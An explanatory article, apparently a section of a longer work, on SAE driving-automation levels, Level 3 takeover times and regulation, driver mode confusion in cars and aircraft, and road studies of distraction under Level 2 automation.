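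The standard covers the moment-to-moment work of driving and leaves out choices such as where to go. For each level, it specifies who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to events, and who takes over when the automation fails or reaches a limit. Another criterion is the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for.

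| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | No sustained automation |
| 1 | Car does one, human the other | Human | Human | Limited domain |
| 2 | Car | Human | Human | Limited domain |
| 3 | Car | Car | Human, on request | Limited domain |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car | Limited domain |
| 5 | Car | Car | Car | Wherever a person could drive |

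Adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed, is Level 1. Adding continuous steering makes it Level 2, so Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2 despite its name. At Level 3 the driver can read or watch a film, where the law allows it, but must resume driving after a takeover request. Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4 because they serve only certain areas. A Level 5 car would have no such limits, and nobody has built one, although *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, by Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, listed Google's self-driving car, the project that became Waymo, as an example.

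The latest edition of the standard is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021), which a standards retailer still listed as current in March 2026. One of its main changes, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), was a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4. The scale excludes hazard warnings because they don't do any of the driving or change the driver's role. Emergency braking doesn't determine a car's level either, so a Level 0 car can have it.

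### A level is a division of duties

*I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (Bierenkoven, November 2026) describes a demonstration of a Mercedes in San Francisco. The car has a Level 2 system that drives through city streets to an address the driver enters. Mercedes's older Drive Pilot was Level 3, but in the United States it worked only below 40 mph on selected highways in California and Nevada. According to EVMagz, it also needed good weather and another vehicle to follow.

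The newer system can handle far more driving, but the driver has to watch all of it. WardsAuto reports that upgrading it to Level 3 would mainly require adding backup systems for steering, braking and power. If a part failed, the car could then keep going long enough to hand control to the driver or stop.

A higher level doesn't imply fewer failures. Suppose a Level 2 system needs the driver's help once every 5,000 km, without warning, and a Level 3 system needs it once every 50 km but always gives ten seconds' warning. The Level 2 system needs help 100 times less often, but its driver can never look away. J3016 states that the levels don't rank systems by merit or sophistication. Carmakers' labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", which do suggest a ranking, are not part of the standard.

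Levels and reliability are somewhat related, though. A carmaker that tells drivers to stop watching needs very good evidence that the system works within its domain. The easiest way to get that evidence is to shrink the domain, which is roughly what Mercedes did with Drive Pilot.

### Who pays for an unexpected failure

At Level 2, the driver has to watch for failures the whole time, so an hour's drive takes an hour of attention even if nothing fails. This is like checking every claim in the expenses example.

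Banks and colleagues argue that this gives people a job they do badly. They analysed video of 12 people who each drove a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on public roads in England, with a safety driver beside them. All but one took their hands off the wheel for at least a minute at some point, long enough to trigger a warning. The paper reports a hands-free total of 21.75 minutes in about eight hours of driving. That is exactly 60 seconds for each of 20 warnings plus 15 seconds for each of the seven that escalated. It leaves out every shorter spell, so the true total was probably higher. Some of these drivers may still have been watching the road carefully while their hands were off the wheel.

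At Level 3 the driver no longer has to supervise the car but must be able to take over at short notice when the system requests it. The effort comes in bursts, and the amount depends on how often the requests come and how hard they are to respond to. A system that made a request every two minutes would hardly be better than Level 2, because the driver would be interrupted too often to follow a film.

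At Level 4 the system has to reach a safe state without help. The carmaker or operator pays for the backup hardware and testing, and perhaps for staff to rescue stranded cars. Passengers may lose time when a car pulls over for a problem a human driver would have handled in seconds. Nobody in the car has a duty to catch failures the system doesn't detect, so the company has to make them extremely rare.

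### Taking over at Level 3

To take over, a driver first has to notice the request. One driver in the Tesla study seemed to be watching the road attentively but missed a dashboard message for 15 seconds, until a tone sounded. The driver then looked confused and put their hands back on the wheel only after the safety driver stepped in. That car was Level 2 and the message was only a request to hold the wheel, but a Level 3 driver absorbed in a film could miss a silent message just as easily.

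The driver then looks up quickly but takes longer to work out what is happening. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between one and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their accuracy in placing the other cars stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

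Drivers usually act before they have that much information. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when they had been holding a device such as a phone.

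Some drivers take much longer when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over with no hazard ahead, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. A slow response may be sensible in this case, since a driver with no reason to hurry can put down a book and check the mirrors before taking the wheel.

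Steering takes longest to recover after a handover. In a simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds before they held the lane steadily.

At 110 km/h a car covers about 30.6 metres each second, so these times correspond to the following distances:

| What happens | Time | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver first responds | 2.7 s | 83 m |
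| Sense of where other cars are stops improving | 7–12 s | 214–367 m |
| Slowest driver resumes control without urgency | 25.7 s | 785 m |
| Steering becomes steady | 35–40 s | 1,070–1,220 m |

The 2.7-second average generally measures only the time until a driver first brakes, steers or otherwise takes control, which may be well before the driver knows whether there is a car in the next lane. An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and a carmaker has to design for them. People in an experiment expect a request to take over within minutes, while the owner of a good Level 3 car might go weeks without an urgent one.

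### The ten seconds in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which came into force in January 2021, is the main international rule for Level 3 cars. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, which means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this, but it may start at once after a severe failure. The car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

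At 110 km/h the car covers about 306 metres in the ten seconds. Stopping at the maximum rate takes another 117 metres, so a car whose driver never responds travels about 420 metres between the request and the stop. At 60 km/h the total is about 200 metres. This helps explain why carmakers began with systems for traffic jams.

The system has to keep driving properly over that whole distance. This is easy when the car is approaching its exit, because the map shows where the exit is and the system can make its request early enough to stop before it. A sudden downpour or a load falling off a lorry comes without warning, so the regulation doesn't rely on the driver for sudden hazards. When a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve by itself, and it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates. Ford, by contrast, designed its Level 2 cruise control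 to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed and left them to the driver.

Ten seconds is a compromise. It is several times the average response in the pooled studies, but the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator would have missed the deadline by more than 15 seconds. British transport officials questioned whether people could resume control safely in that time. A longer wait would give drivers more time to understand the traffic, but the system would have to keep driving for longer in conditions it may already be handling poorly. The fallback is also risky, because a car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard for everyone behind it.

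### When no request comes

All of this depends on the system detecting that it has a problem. If a car loses track of a lane boundary and starts following another marking, as in the example from Mole and colleagues, its software may not detect the error. The system then makes no request and starts no minimum risk manoeuvre, so the ten-second period never begins.

If a car has 80 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane and drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it crosses the line after 1.6 seconds. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road has some chance of correcting the drift in time, while a Level 3 driver who is watching a film has almost none. The Level 3 driver isn't at fault for this, because Level 3 doesn't require drivers to watch the road while the system is driving.

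A Level 3 system therefore has to fail silently much less often than a Level 2 system to be equally safe. If Level 2 drivers caught 80 percent of silent failures and Level 3 drivers caught none, the Level 3 system could have only a fifth as many per kilometre. Under J3016, Level 3 drivers are still expected to respond to obvious failures without a request, for example when a broken steering part makes the car pull hard to one side, which the driver would feel.

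Test driving can't easily show that silent failures are rare enough. *我国首批 L3 级自动驾驶车型准入许可公布* (轮胎上的印迹, 2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker BAIC put a Level 3 car through the equivalent of more than 800,000 km of testing. Even if testers had seen no silent failures in that distance, they could be 95 percent confident only that such failures happened less than about once in 270,000 km. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drove 5,000 km a year in Level 3 could still have up to about 190 silent failures a year. BAIC also tested how the car behaves when parts fail, as carmakers must, because distance alone isn't enough evidence.

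### Level 3 in late 2026

Level 3 cars have been available in small numbers since 2021, when Honda leased 100 of them in Japan. Mercedes won German approval for Drive Pilot at the end of that year, and BMW followed in March 2024 with a system for its 7 Series. By late 2026, Mercedes and BMW had stopped offering Level 3 on their new flagship cars.

heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported in February that BMW was dropping its system, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. The option cost €6,000 and worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. BMW's Level 2 motorway assistant works at up to 130 km/h, as part of a €1,450 package on another model, but the driver has to keep watching the road. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) adds that BMW can offer its Level 2 system in 60 countries. BMW is still developing Level 3, according to Padeanu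 (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*.

Mercedes removed Drive Pilot from the S-Class in January 2026 and later from the EQS, just over a year after raising the system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h. Early in the year it told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, but by November its plans seem to have changed. According to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that the early system had been of limited use and that Mercedes intended to go straight to Level 4, with mass production after 2030. Stellantis announced a Level 3 system in February 2025 but shelved it before it reached any customers, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

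The weak demand isn't surprising, because the narrow domain that made Drive Pilot dependable also left its owners few chances to use it. The system cost American drivers $2,500 a year. A commuter who could use it for ten minutes on each of 220 working days would free up about 37 hours of attention, at $68 an hour. With half an hour of use a day, the price would have been about $23 an hour.

China is cautiously moving in the other direction. In December 2025 regulators conditionally approved Level 3 cars from Changan and BAIC, and an official said in October 2026 that a second round of pilots was under way, according to 经济参考报's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026). *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (2026), a machine-written news summary by AI透视镜, gives the speed limits as 50 km/h for the Changan, on congested expressways in Chongqing, and 80 km/h for the BAIC, on set roads in Beijing. Both must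 stay in one lane. Designated companies run the cars, and the public can ride in them but not buy them.

经济日报's *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* (2026) points out that every car on sale to drivers in China is Level 2 at most, and more than 70 percent of new passenger cars there have Level 2 features. Now that the German systems have been withdrawn, there may be no country where a private buyer can easily order a new Level 3 car.

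### Should carmakers skip the middle levels?

In 2012 Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways. The employees promised to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. According to a report Google published in 2015, one of them searched the back seat at 65 mph for a laptop to charge a phone from. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, said in 2017 that others had napped or put on make-up. Google concluded that people trust such a system too much once they see it work, so it decided not to sell supervised driving and to build cars that would never need a driver to take over.

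These are anecdotes from one company's staff, without a published rate of lapses. But the employees had promised to pay attention and knew they were on film, so ordinary owners would probably do no better. The anecdotes also fit what Parasuraman and colleagues found in the laboratory about people who supervise steady automation while doing something else.

Elon Musk argued the opposite in Tesla's 2016 master plan. He wrote that partial automation, used correctly, was already safer than a person driving alone, so delaying it for fear of bad press or lawsuits would be "morally reprehensible". Gradual deployment also brings in money and road data years before a driverless car is ready. Google could afford to wait, but most carmakers have to sell cars every year. Mercedes describes its Level 2 system as a foundation for higher levels, which can reuse its sensors and central computer.

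Much of the disagreement is about whether the system will be "used correctly". It can only help if drivers watch the road as well as they would when driving by hand, but if its success makes them stop watching, it has to be good enough to make up for their lost attention. Progress at Level 2 also does not lead automatically to Level 4. Better software means fewer interventions, but a car that needs help once a month still needs someone in the driving seat, and that person will be less ready to take over than one who had to do so every day.

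Google skipped Level 3 by removing the human driver altogether. Mercedes and BMW have dropped it and now sell Level 2 systems that work at higher speeds and in more places, so their customers will supervise more than before. Bainbridge's argument is a stronger objection to this choice than to Level 3, which only requires the driver to respond to a request to take over.

Critics also object that numbering the levels from 0 to 5 suggests a steady progression, although the human's job doesn't get steadily easier. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 removes most of the physical work, but the driver must still watch the road. Level 3 removes the watching but adds the risk that the car will suddenly hand back control. In 2023 Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed describing cars instead by whether the driver must keep their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

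Banks and colleagues complain that the levels don't specify what a driver may and may not do. They distinguish three roles: driving, monitoring and not driving. At Level 2 a person should only drive or monitor, but nothing in the car's behaviour stops them from ceasing to do either. This complaint is partly out of date, because SAE's public chart now states that people are driving whenever a Level 2 feature is on, even with their feet off the pedals. But few drivers will have seen the chart, and a car that steers itself smoothly for an hour feels much the same at either level.

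## How drivers confuse automation modes

Many cars offer more than one SAE level, so the driver has to know which one is active. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to an input or a situation. With Caps Lock on, for example, a keyboard is in a mode where the same keys produce capitals. Mode confusion is a person's false belief about which mode an automated system is in, or about what that mode does. A mode error is an action that suits the mode the person has in mind but not the actual one. Someone who wrongly thinks Caps Lock is off has mode confusion, and makes a mode error by typing a password as usual.

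Mode confusion can make a system that works perfectly seem unpredictable. Suppose a car's lane centring, which keeps it in the middle of its lane, handles every bend correctly while it is on. On a journey with 100 bends, the driver unknowingly switches it off just before three of them. To the driver, the steering seems to fail on those three bends, with no warning or obvious pattern. Better sensors wouldn't prevent this, because the lane centring was off.

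### From the cockpit to the car

Much of the early research on mode confusion was about airliners, whose autopilots have many modes. In 1989 the psychologist Earl Wiener described pilots asking what the automation was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods explained in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that older systems changed mode only when somebody switched them, while newer ones could also change on reaching a target altitude or a safety limit. Pilots therefore made a new kind of mode error, in which they failed to act because they had missed a change that nobody had commanded.

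Before Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, the crew caused a mode change without realising it. The NTSB reconstructed the approach in a 2014 report. The Boeing 777 was landing in clear weather, but the ground equipment that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, and the aircraft was too high.

At about 1,600 feet, the pilot flying tried to descend faster by selecting an autopilot mode called "flight level change". That mode takes the aircraft to the altitude the pilots have set. They had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which had been controlling the airspeed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are. The display showed the change, but none of the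 three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

The pilot then pointed the nose down and left the speed to the autothrottle. At 500 feet the aircraft was at the correct approach speed of 137 knots, but it was still slowing and its engines were idling. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The aircraft hit the sea wall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

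The pilot expected the autothrottle to add thrust if the aircraft became too slow. It does this in some other modes but not in HOLD, so it was working as designed. The NTSB listed the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control among the probable causes, and concluded that the system's complexity and inadequate documentation had made a mode error more likely. It also blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, waiting too long to abandon the landing, and not monitoring the airspeed, which would have revealed the mode error.

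### What causes the confusion

The same control can do different things in different modes. On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, pilots used one knob to set the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another. The digits 33 could mean 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet a minute, which is about four times as steep at approach speed. In January 1992, an A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg while descending at about 3,300 feet a minute, and 87 people died. The French investigators couldn't establish the cause for certain, but they considered confusion between these modes one of the most likely explanations.

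Car controls can be just as ambiguous. *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2024) compared the owner's manuals of nine models, each from a different brand. Braking switches off adaptive cruise control in all nine, but steering assistance in only five. In some of the cars, a long press of the accelerator also switches off a function, while a short press only speeds the car up. A driver who changes brands may therefore have to relearn what the pedals do.

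A mode can also change as a side effect of something else the driver does. Ford's BlueCruise, the Level 2 system in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode. According to the NTSB, the hands-free mode is available only on certain mapped motorways and at cruising speeds up to 80 mph, while the hands-required mode can be used on any type of road at up to 113 mph. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, perhaps to overtake a lorry, BlueCruise switches to hands-required mode.

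A driver who only wants to go faster can unintentionally switch the car from a hands-free mode to one that requires holding the wheel, although the car steers in both. The instrument panel shows a different icon for each mode, but a driver who misses the change gets a visual warning only after 15 seconds without touching the wheel, by which time the car has travelled a third of a mile. This confusion is fairly harmless if the driver is watching the road, as both modes require. The NTSB blamed two fatal BlueCruise crashes partly on distraction and overreliance, and did not list mode confusion as a cause.

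The two icons also don't fully show what the car will do. In either mode, the driver can turn automatic emergency braking on or off and choose ordinary cruise control or a version that adapts to the speed limit. "BlueCruise is on" can therefore mean any of eight combinations of mode and settings.

Drivers may miss a change of mode even when the car announces it. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, describe an earlier road study by Wilson and colleagues, in which drivers often realized the automation was off because the car didn't slow down when they expected it to, rather than from the display. Drivers also failed to notice an accidental switch-off that the car had signalled with a sound.

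### Finding the step where driver and car diverge

Some actions switch off only part of the automation. In all nine of the cars whose manuals Kim and colleagues compared, cruise control stays on after the driver turns the steering wheel, but in five of them the steering assistance switches off. A simplified version of such a car has two functions, cruise control and lane centring, and responds to three actions:

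- Pressing a button turns both functions on.
- Braking turns both off.
- Turning the wheel turns lane centring off and leaves cruise control as it was.

This is a state machine, meaning a list of the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A driver's beliefs about the car can also form a state machine. Suppose Ana believes that turning the wheel switches everything off, as braking does. Ben believes that the car lets him steer for a moment and then resumes. Each of them drives the car at 110 km/h on a motorway:

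| Event | What the car does | What Ana believes | What Ben believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the button | Controls speed and steering | Both are on | Both are on |
| Driver steers around some debris | Controls speed only | Both are off | Both are on |
| The road bends | Goes straight on unless the driver steers | She has to steer | The car will steer |
| Driver reaches the exit with both feet off the pedals | Holds 110 km/h | The car will slow down | The car will hold its speed |

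Both drivers' beliefs become false when they steer around the debris, but nothing goes wrong immediately. Ben discovers his mistake at the bend. If the bend has a radius of one kilometre and his car starts 80 centimetres from the line, it crosses the line after about 40 metres, or 1.3 seconds. Ana takes the same bend safely because she is steering, but she is surprised at the exit when the car doesn't slow down. By then she may have forgotten the debris and see no reason for the car's behaviour.

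Ben could make the same mistake even if he knew the rule. If he nudged the wheel without noticing, he would still think lane centring was on. Teaching drivers the rules therefore can't remove all mode confusion, because drivers also have to notice each event that changes the mode.

In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002), the computer scientist John Rushby showed how to automate the search for such mismatches. His method uses one state machine to represent the automation and another to represent what the operator believes about it. A program called a model checker starts the two in matching states and checks every combination of states that any series of events could produce. If it finds a mismatch, it prints the sequence of events that led to it.

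For Ana's car, the program has six cases to check. Her belief can match the car's actual state when both functions are off or when both are on, and there are three possible actions from each of these states. Only turning the wheel while both functions are on leads to a mismatch, so the program would report "press the button, turn the wheel". Checking every case by hand is easy for two functions, but a system with 20 on-off settings can have more than a million states.

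Rushby tested the method on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. Pilots could reasonably expect the aircraft to level off at the target altitude they had set. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for leveling off. If the pilot then adjusted the rate of climb, the autopilot left that mode and the aircraft kept climbing, with nothing set to stop it at the target. The model checker found this sequence automatically.

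The model checker's results depend on the beliefs someone enters. Rushby suggests taking these from training materials or human factors experts, but drivers may believe something no expert has thought of. It also doesn't show how often a mismatch will happen or how much harm it will do. It is most useful for testing a proposed design. For example, if the carmaker changed the design so that steering switched off both functions, the car would match Ana's beliefs, but Ben would be wrong about the speed as well as the steering.

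### What drivers expect after they intervene

Carmakers could try to design for whatever most drivers believe, but drivers disagree. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 838 licensed drivers, mostly in the United States and Britain, said who would mainly control the speed, the following distance and the steering after someone intervened in automated driving. These percentages expected the driver to do it:

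| What happens | Level 2: speed | Level 2: steering | Level 3: speed | Level 3: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 87% | 77% | 83% | 52% |
| Driver turns the wheel | 46% | 94% | 43% | 85% |
| Driver presses the accelerator | 86% | 44% | 82% | 41% |
| Car makes a takeover request | Not asked | Not asked | Over 90% | Over 90% |

People largely agreed that braking gives the driver control of the speed and that turning the wheel gives the driver control of the steering. They split almost evenly on whether turning the wheel also switches off cruise control, as Ana believes, although none of the nine cars works that way. Few shared Ben's belief that the car goes on steering. On average, fewer than 3 percent chose "I don't know" on each question, so most people seem not to have realised they were guessing.

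Drivers also expected more from the car at Level 3. After braking, turning the wheel or accelerating, between 23 and 40 percent wouldn't keep their hands on the wheel, compared with less than 1 percent at Level 2. They also differed on how to respond to a takeover request. When they could choose several methods, 73 percent would put their hands on the wheel, 55 percent would brake and 34 percent would press a button. If a car accepted only one of these methods, some drivers could think they had taken over when they hadn't.

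The survey may overstate the confusion. Respondents were imagining a car without a display or any physical feedback, and only about half of them had used adaptive cruise control. They also read in the introduction that the actions in the scenarios might turn the automation off, which could have encouraged them to answer "the driver". Some steering systems only assist a driver who is already steering, so someone who understands such a system might say the driver is mainly steering even while it is on.

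Some owners don't know which functions their cars have. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 American owners of recent models that came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. About 17 percent believed their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29 percent believed it had no lane keeping. The researchers checked the answers against a catalogue, not the cars, so a few of these owners may have been right.

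### Mode confusion on the road

The highway study by Kim and colleagues tested what happens when one car offers manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. In September 2022, 16 people each drove a modified Volvo for about 45 minutes near Gothenburg, on a highway with speeds up to 80 km/h. The Level 2 system was real, but for Level 3 a driver hidden in the back seat took control, so the participants thought the car was driving itself. In each direction, the car offered Level 3 on set stretches totalling about eight minutes and made four takeover requests.

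| What drivers did | Times observed | Number of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 when it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

(The paper's text says that four drivers tried to start Level 3 when it was unavailable, but its table says 15. Four seems likelier, because the text describes the same people trying repeatedly.)

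The drivers who accidentally switched off Level 2 did so by pressing the brake or the accelerator. They eventually saw on the display that it was off, but didn't understand why, and they made the same mistake again. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

The confusion after takeover requests could be more dangerous. The car always returned to manual driving, but two of the three confused drivers expected it to go back to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3. A driver who expects this might wait for the car to brake when nobody is controlling the speed. All three cases came after the driver's first takeover request, which suggests people quickly learn that the car returns to manual driving, but an owner might get that first request at 130 km/h with no researcher in the car.

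The drivers tried two displays, one on the way out and the other on the way back. According to *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025), the newer one was meant to correct problems with the older one by stating the driver's responsibilities more clearly. With the newer display, drivers tried to start Level 3 at the wrong time only three times instead of 16, but they took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 seven times instead of four. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that preconceptions about automation cause many of the errors, whatever the display. That is plausible, but with so few drivers, a few people who repeat a mistake can change the totals a lot. The older display also had a larger picture of a hand on the wheel, which may explain why drivers let go less often with it.

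This study can't show that adding Level 3 caused the errors, because no one drove a car with Level 2 alone. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues that made this comparison and found more mode errors when people switched between Levels 2 and 3 than when they had only Level 2. The Gothenburg drivers also had to hold down two buttons to end Level 3. For safety, the researchers had told them not to brake or steer while it was on, although many drivers would brake or steer in an emergency.

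Banks and colleagues found mode confusion even in a car without Level 3 automation. They filmed 12 people driving a Tesla in England, and four of them thought Autopilot was on when it was off, five times in total. One driver tried to switch it on with the control stalk and let go of the wheel, although the display showed that the car was still in manual mode. The driver then looked at the display and quickly took hold of the wheel again.

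Another driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would leave the main road by itself. The driver signalled and kept both hands close to the wheel, but a small steering movement had already switched Autopilot off. When the car didn't turn, the driver took the wheel and told the others, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it", without realising that nobody had been steering. The driver was watching the road and ready to act, so inattention to the traffic can't explain the mistake.

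Confusion was probably more common than in ordinary driving. The video came from an experiment on handing over control, in which researchers kept prompting drivers to switch Autopilot on and off. This gave the drivers more chances to lose track of which mode they were in. They were also new to the car. Both road studies show that mode confusion happens easily to attentive people, but they can't show how often it happens to experienced owners.

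### When behaviour is a poor guide to belief

Researchers often infer mode confusion from what a driver does, a practice Plum and Shi (2025) criticise in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*. They give the example of someone who texts while using a Level 2 system. The driver may think the car is in a mode that allows texting, which is mode confusion. But the driver may instead know that it isn't and decide that answering a spouse is more important. This is misuse, and a clearer display of the mode would not prevent it.

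A confused driver may still do the right thing by luck or because the car prompts it, so correct behaviour doesn't prove that the driver understands the mode. Plum and Shi also distinguish between knowing what each mode does and knowing which one is active, since a driver can be right about one and wrong about the other.

Researchers can greatly overestimate mode confusion if they count every driver who lets go of the wheel as confused. Suppose that 10 of 100 drivers in Level 2 wrongly believe they are in Level 3, and all 10 let go of the wheel. Another 20 know they are in Level 2 but let go because their arms are tired. The researchers would report that 30% of drivers were confused, three times the true rate.

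This criticism applies to some of the errors in the Gothenburg study. The drivers who let go of the wheel in Level 2 may have been confused about the mode, but on two of the 11 occasions their hands hovered near it, as if they were testing the system. Holding the wheel in Level 3 is allowed, and may only mean that the driver didn't trust the car. The evidence about takeover requests is better, because the drivers said they were unsure of the mode. Banks and colleagues likewise defined mode confusion by what drivers said, which is harder to mistake for misuse but misses anyone who was confused and said nothing. Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures, and note that no standard test exists.

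It can be just as hard to identify mode confusion after a crash. On 14 July 2026, Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, was driving his Tesla through Palo Alto at about 20 mph when he dropped his phone. He told reporters that he took his eyes off the road for two seconds to look for it, according to KTVU's *49ers' Kyle Shanahan takes blame for Palo Alto crash*. The car drifted into oncoming traffic and hit an SUV. Electrek's *49ers' Shanahan crashed his Tesla on Autopilot reaching for his phone* reports that Shanahan had a concussion and several broken bones, and that the other driver had no serious injuries.

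At a press conference in August, Kyle Shanahan said he had been using Autopilot before his accident but didn't know whether it had malfunctioned or he had "knocked it off" when he turned around, according to NBC Sports' *Kyle Shanahan says his Tesla was on autopilot before accident* (2026). Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* later reported that he had wrongly assumed the system was engaged, which is more definite than his remarks quoted by NBC Sports.

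If Autopilot was on and steered into the other lane, this was a silent failure. If Shanahan switched it off by bumping the wheel, he was confused about the mode, much like the driver in England whose small steering movement went unnoticed. Both would have felt the same from the driver's seat, so his account can't show which happened, though the car's records might. He had used Autopilot for nine years and said he had "zero worries" with it on at 20 mph. Looking away wasn't in itself a mode error, because Autopilot requires the driver to watch the road even when it is working.

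## Road evidence on supervised and driverless cars

Shanahan might have looked down for his phone in a car with no automation. To find out whether supervised automation makes drivers look away more often, researchers have recorded people with in-car cameras over weeks of ordinary driving.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, ran a study of partial automation with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers recorded how often drivers did other things that needed their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

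*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* covers 29 drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist. Volvo updated the software twice during the three-year study, so the researchers divided the drivers into two groups of ten and a final group of nine. All three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving without it. In the first two groups, distraction while using Pilot Assist increased in the second half of the month. The last group showed no such increase, but its drivers were distracted more than 30 percent of the time they used the system.

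Those nine had improved lane centring and updated attention reminders, but this may not be why they differed. By then the researchers were also recruiting only people who did a lot of highway driving.

An earlier study of ten S90 drivers found a larger change. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

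### A different comparison

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) got a more reassuring result in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. They lent 30 commuters in Utah a car with Level 2 automation for six to eight weeks. On one randomly chosen day each week, the drivers had to leave the automation off. The researchers compared that day with another from the same week, with similar weather, when drivers could choose whether to use the automation. While coding the drivers' behaviour, the researchers covered the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on.

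On days when drivers could choose whether to use the automation, they texted more and looked more tired with it on than with it off. But they did not text significantly more or look significantly more tired with it on than on days when they had to drive without it. Only listening to the radio was more common with automation in both comparisons.

The likely explanation is that drivers choose when to use automation. Cooper's drivers used it less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, which are also bad times to text. Suppose a commuter texts 10 percent of the time in light traffic and 2 percent of the time in heavy traffic, whether or not the automation is on. The commuter uses automation for 90 percent of the time in light traffic and 30 percent in heavy traffic. A recording of 100 minutes, half of them in each kind of traffic, would show:

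| | Minutes in light traffic | Minutes in heavy traffic | Share of time spent texting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 45 | 15 | 8% |
| Automation off | 5 | 35 | 3% |

If drivers choose when to use automation, it can appear to more than double their texting even when it has no effect. The Volvo study may have overstated the effect of Pilot Assist in this way, because it compared driving with and without the system and let drivers choose when to use it.

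This doesn't easily explain why distraction rose over the month. Cooper's drivers also used their phones more as the weeks went by, whether the automation was on or off. They may have been getting used to a borrowed car with a camera in it, and the same could be true of the Volvo drivers.

Cooper's study doesn't rule out an effect of automation either, because with 30 drivers it could have missed a moderate increase in texting. The cars also issued more warnings to hold the wheel or watch the road as the weeks passed, which suggests people were supervising less carefully. Automation probably makes some drivers less attentive, but by less than the simple comparison implies. Even a driver who texts no more than before may supervise poorly, because the car can now make steering mistakes of its own.

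### Insurance claims and police reports

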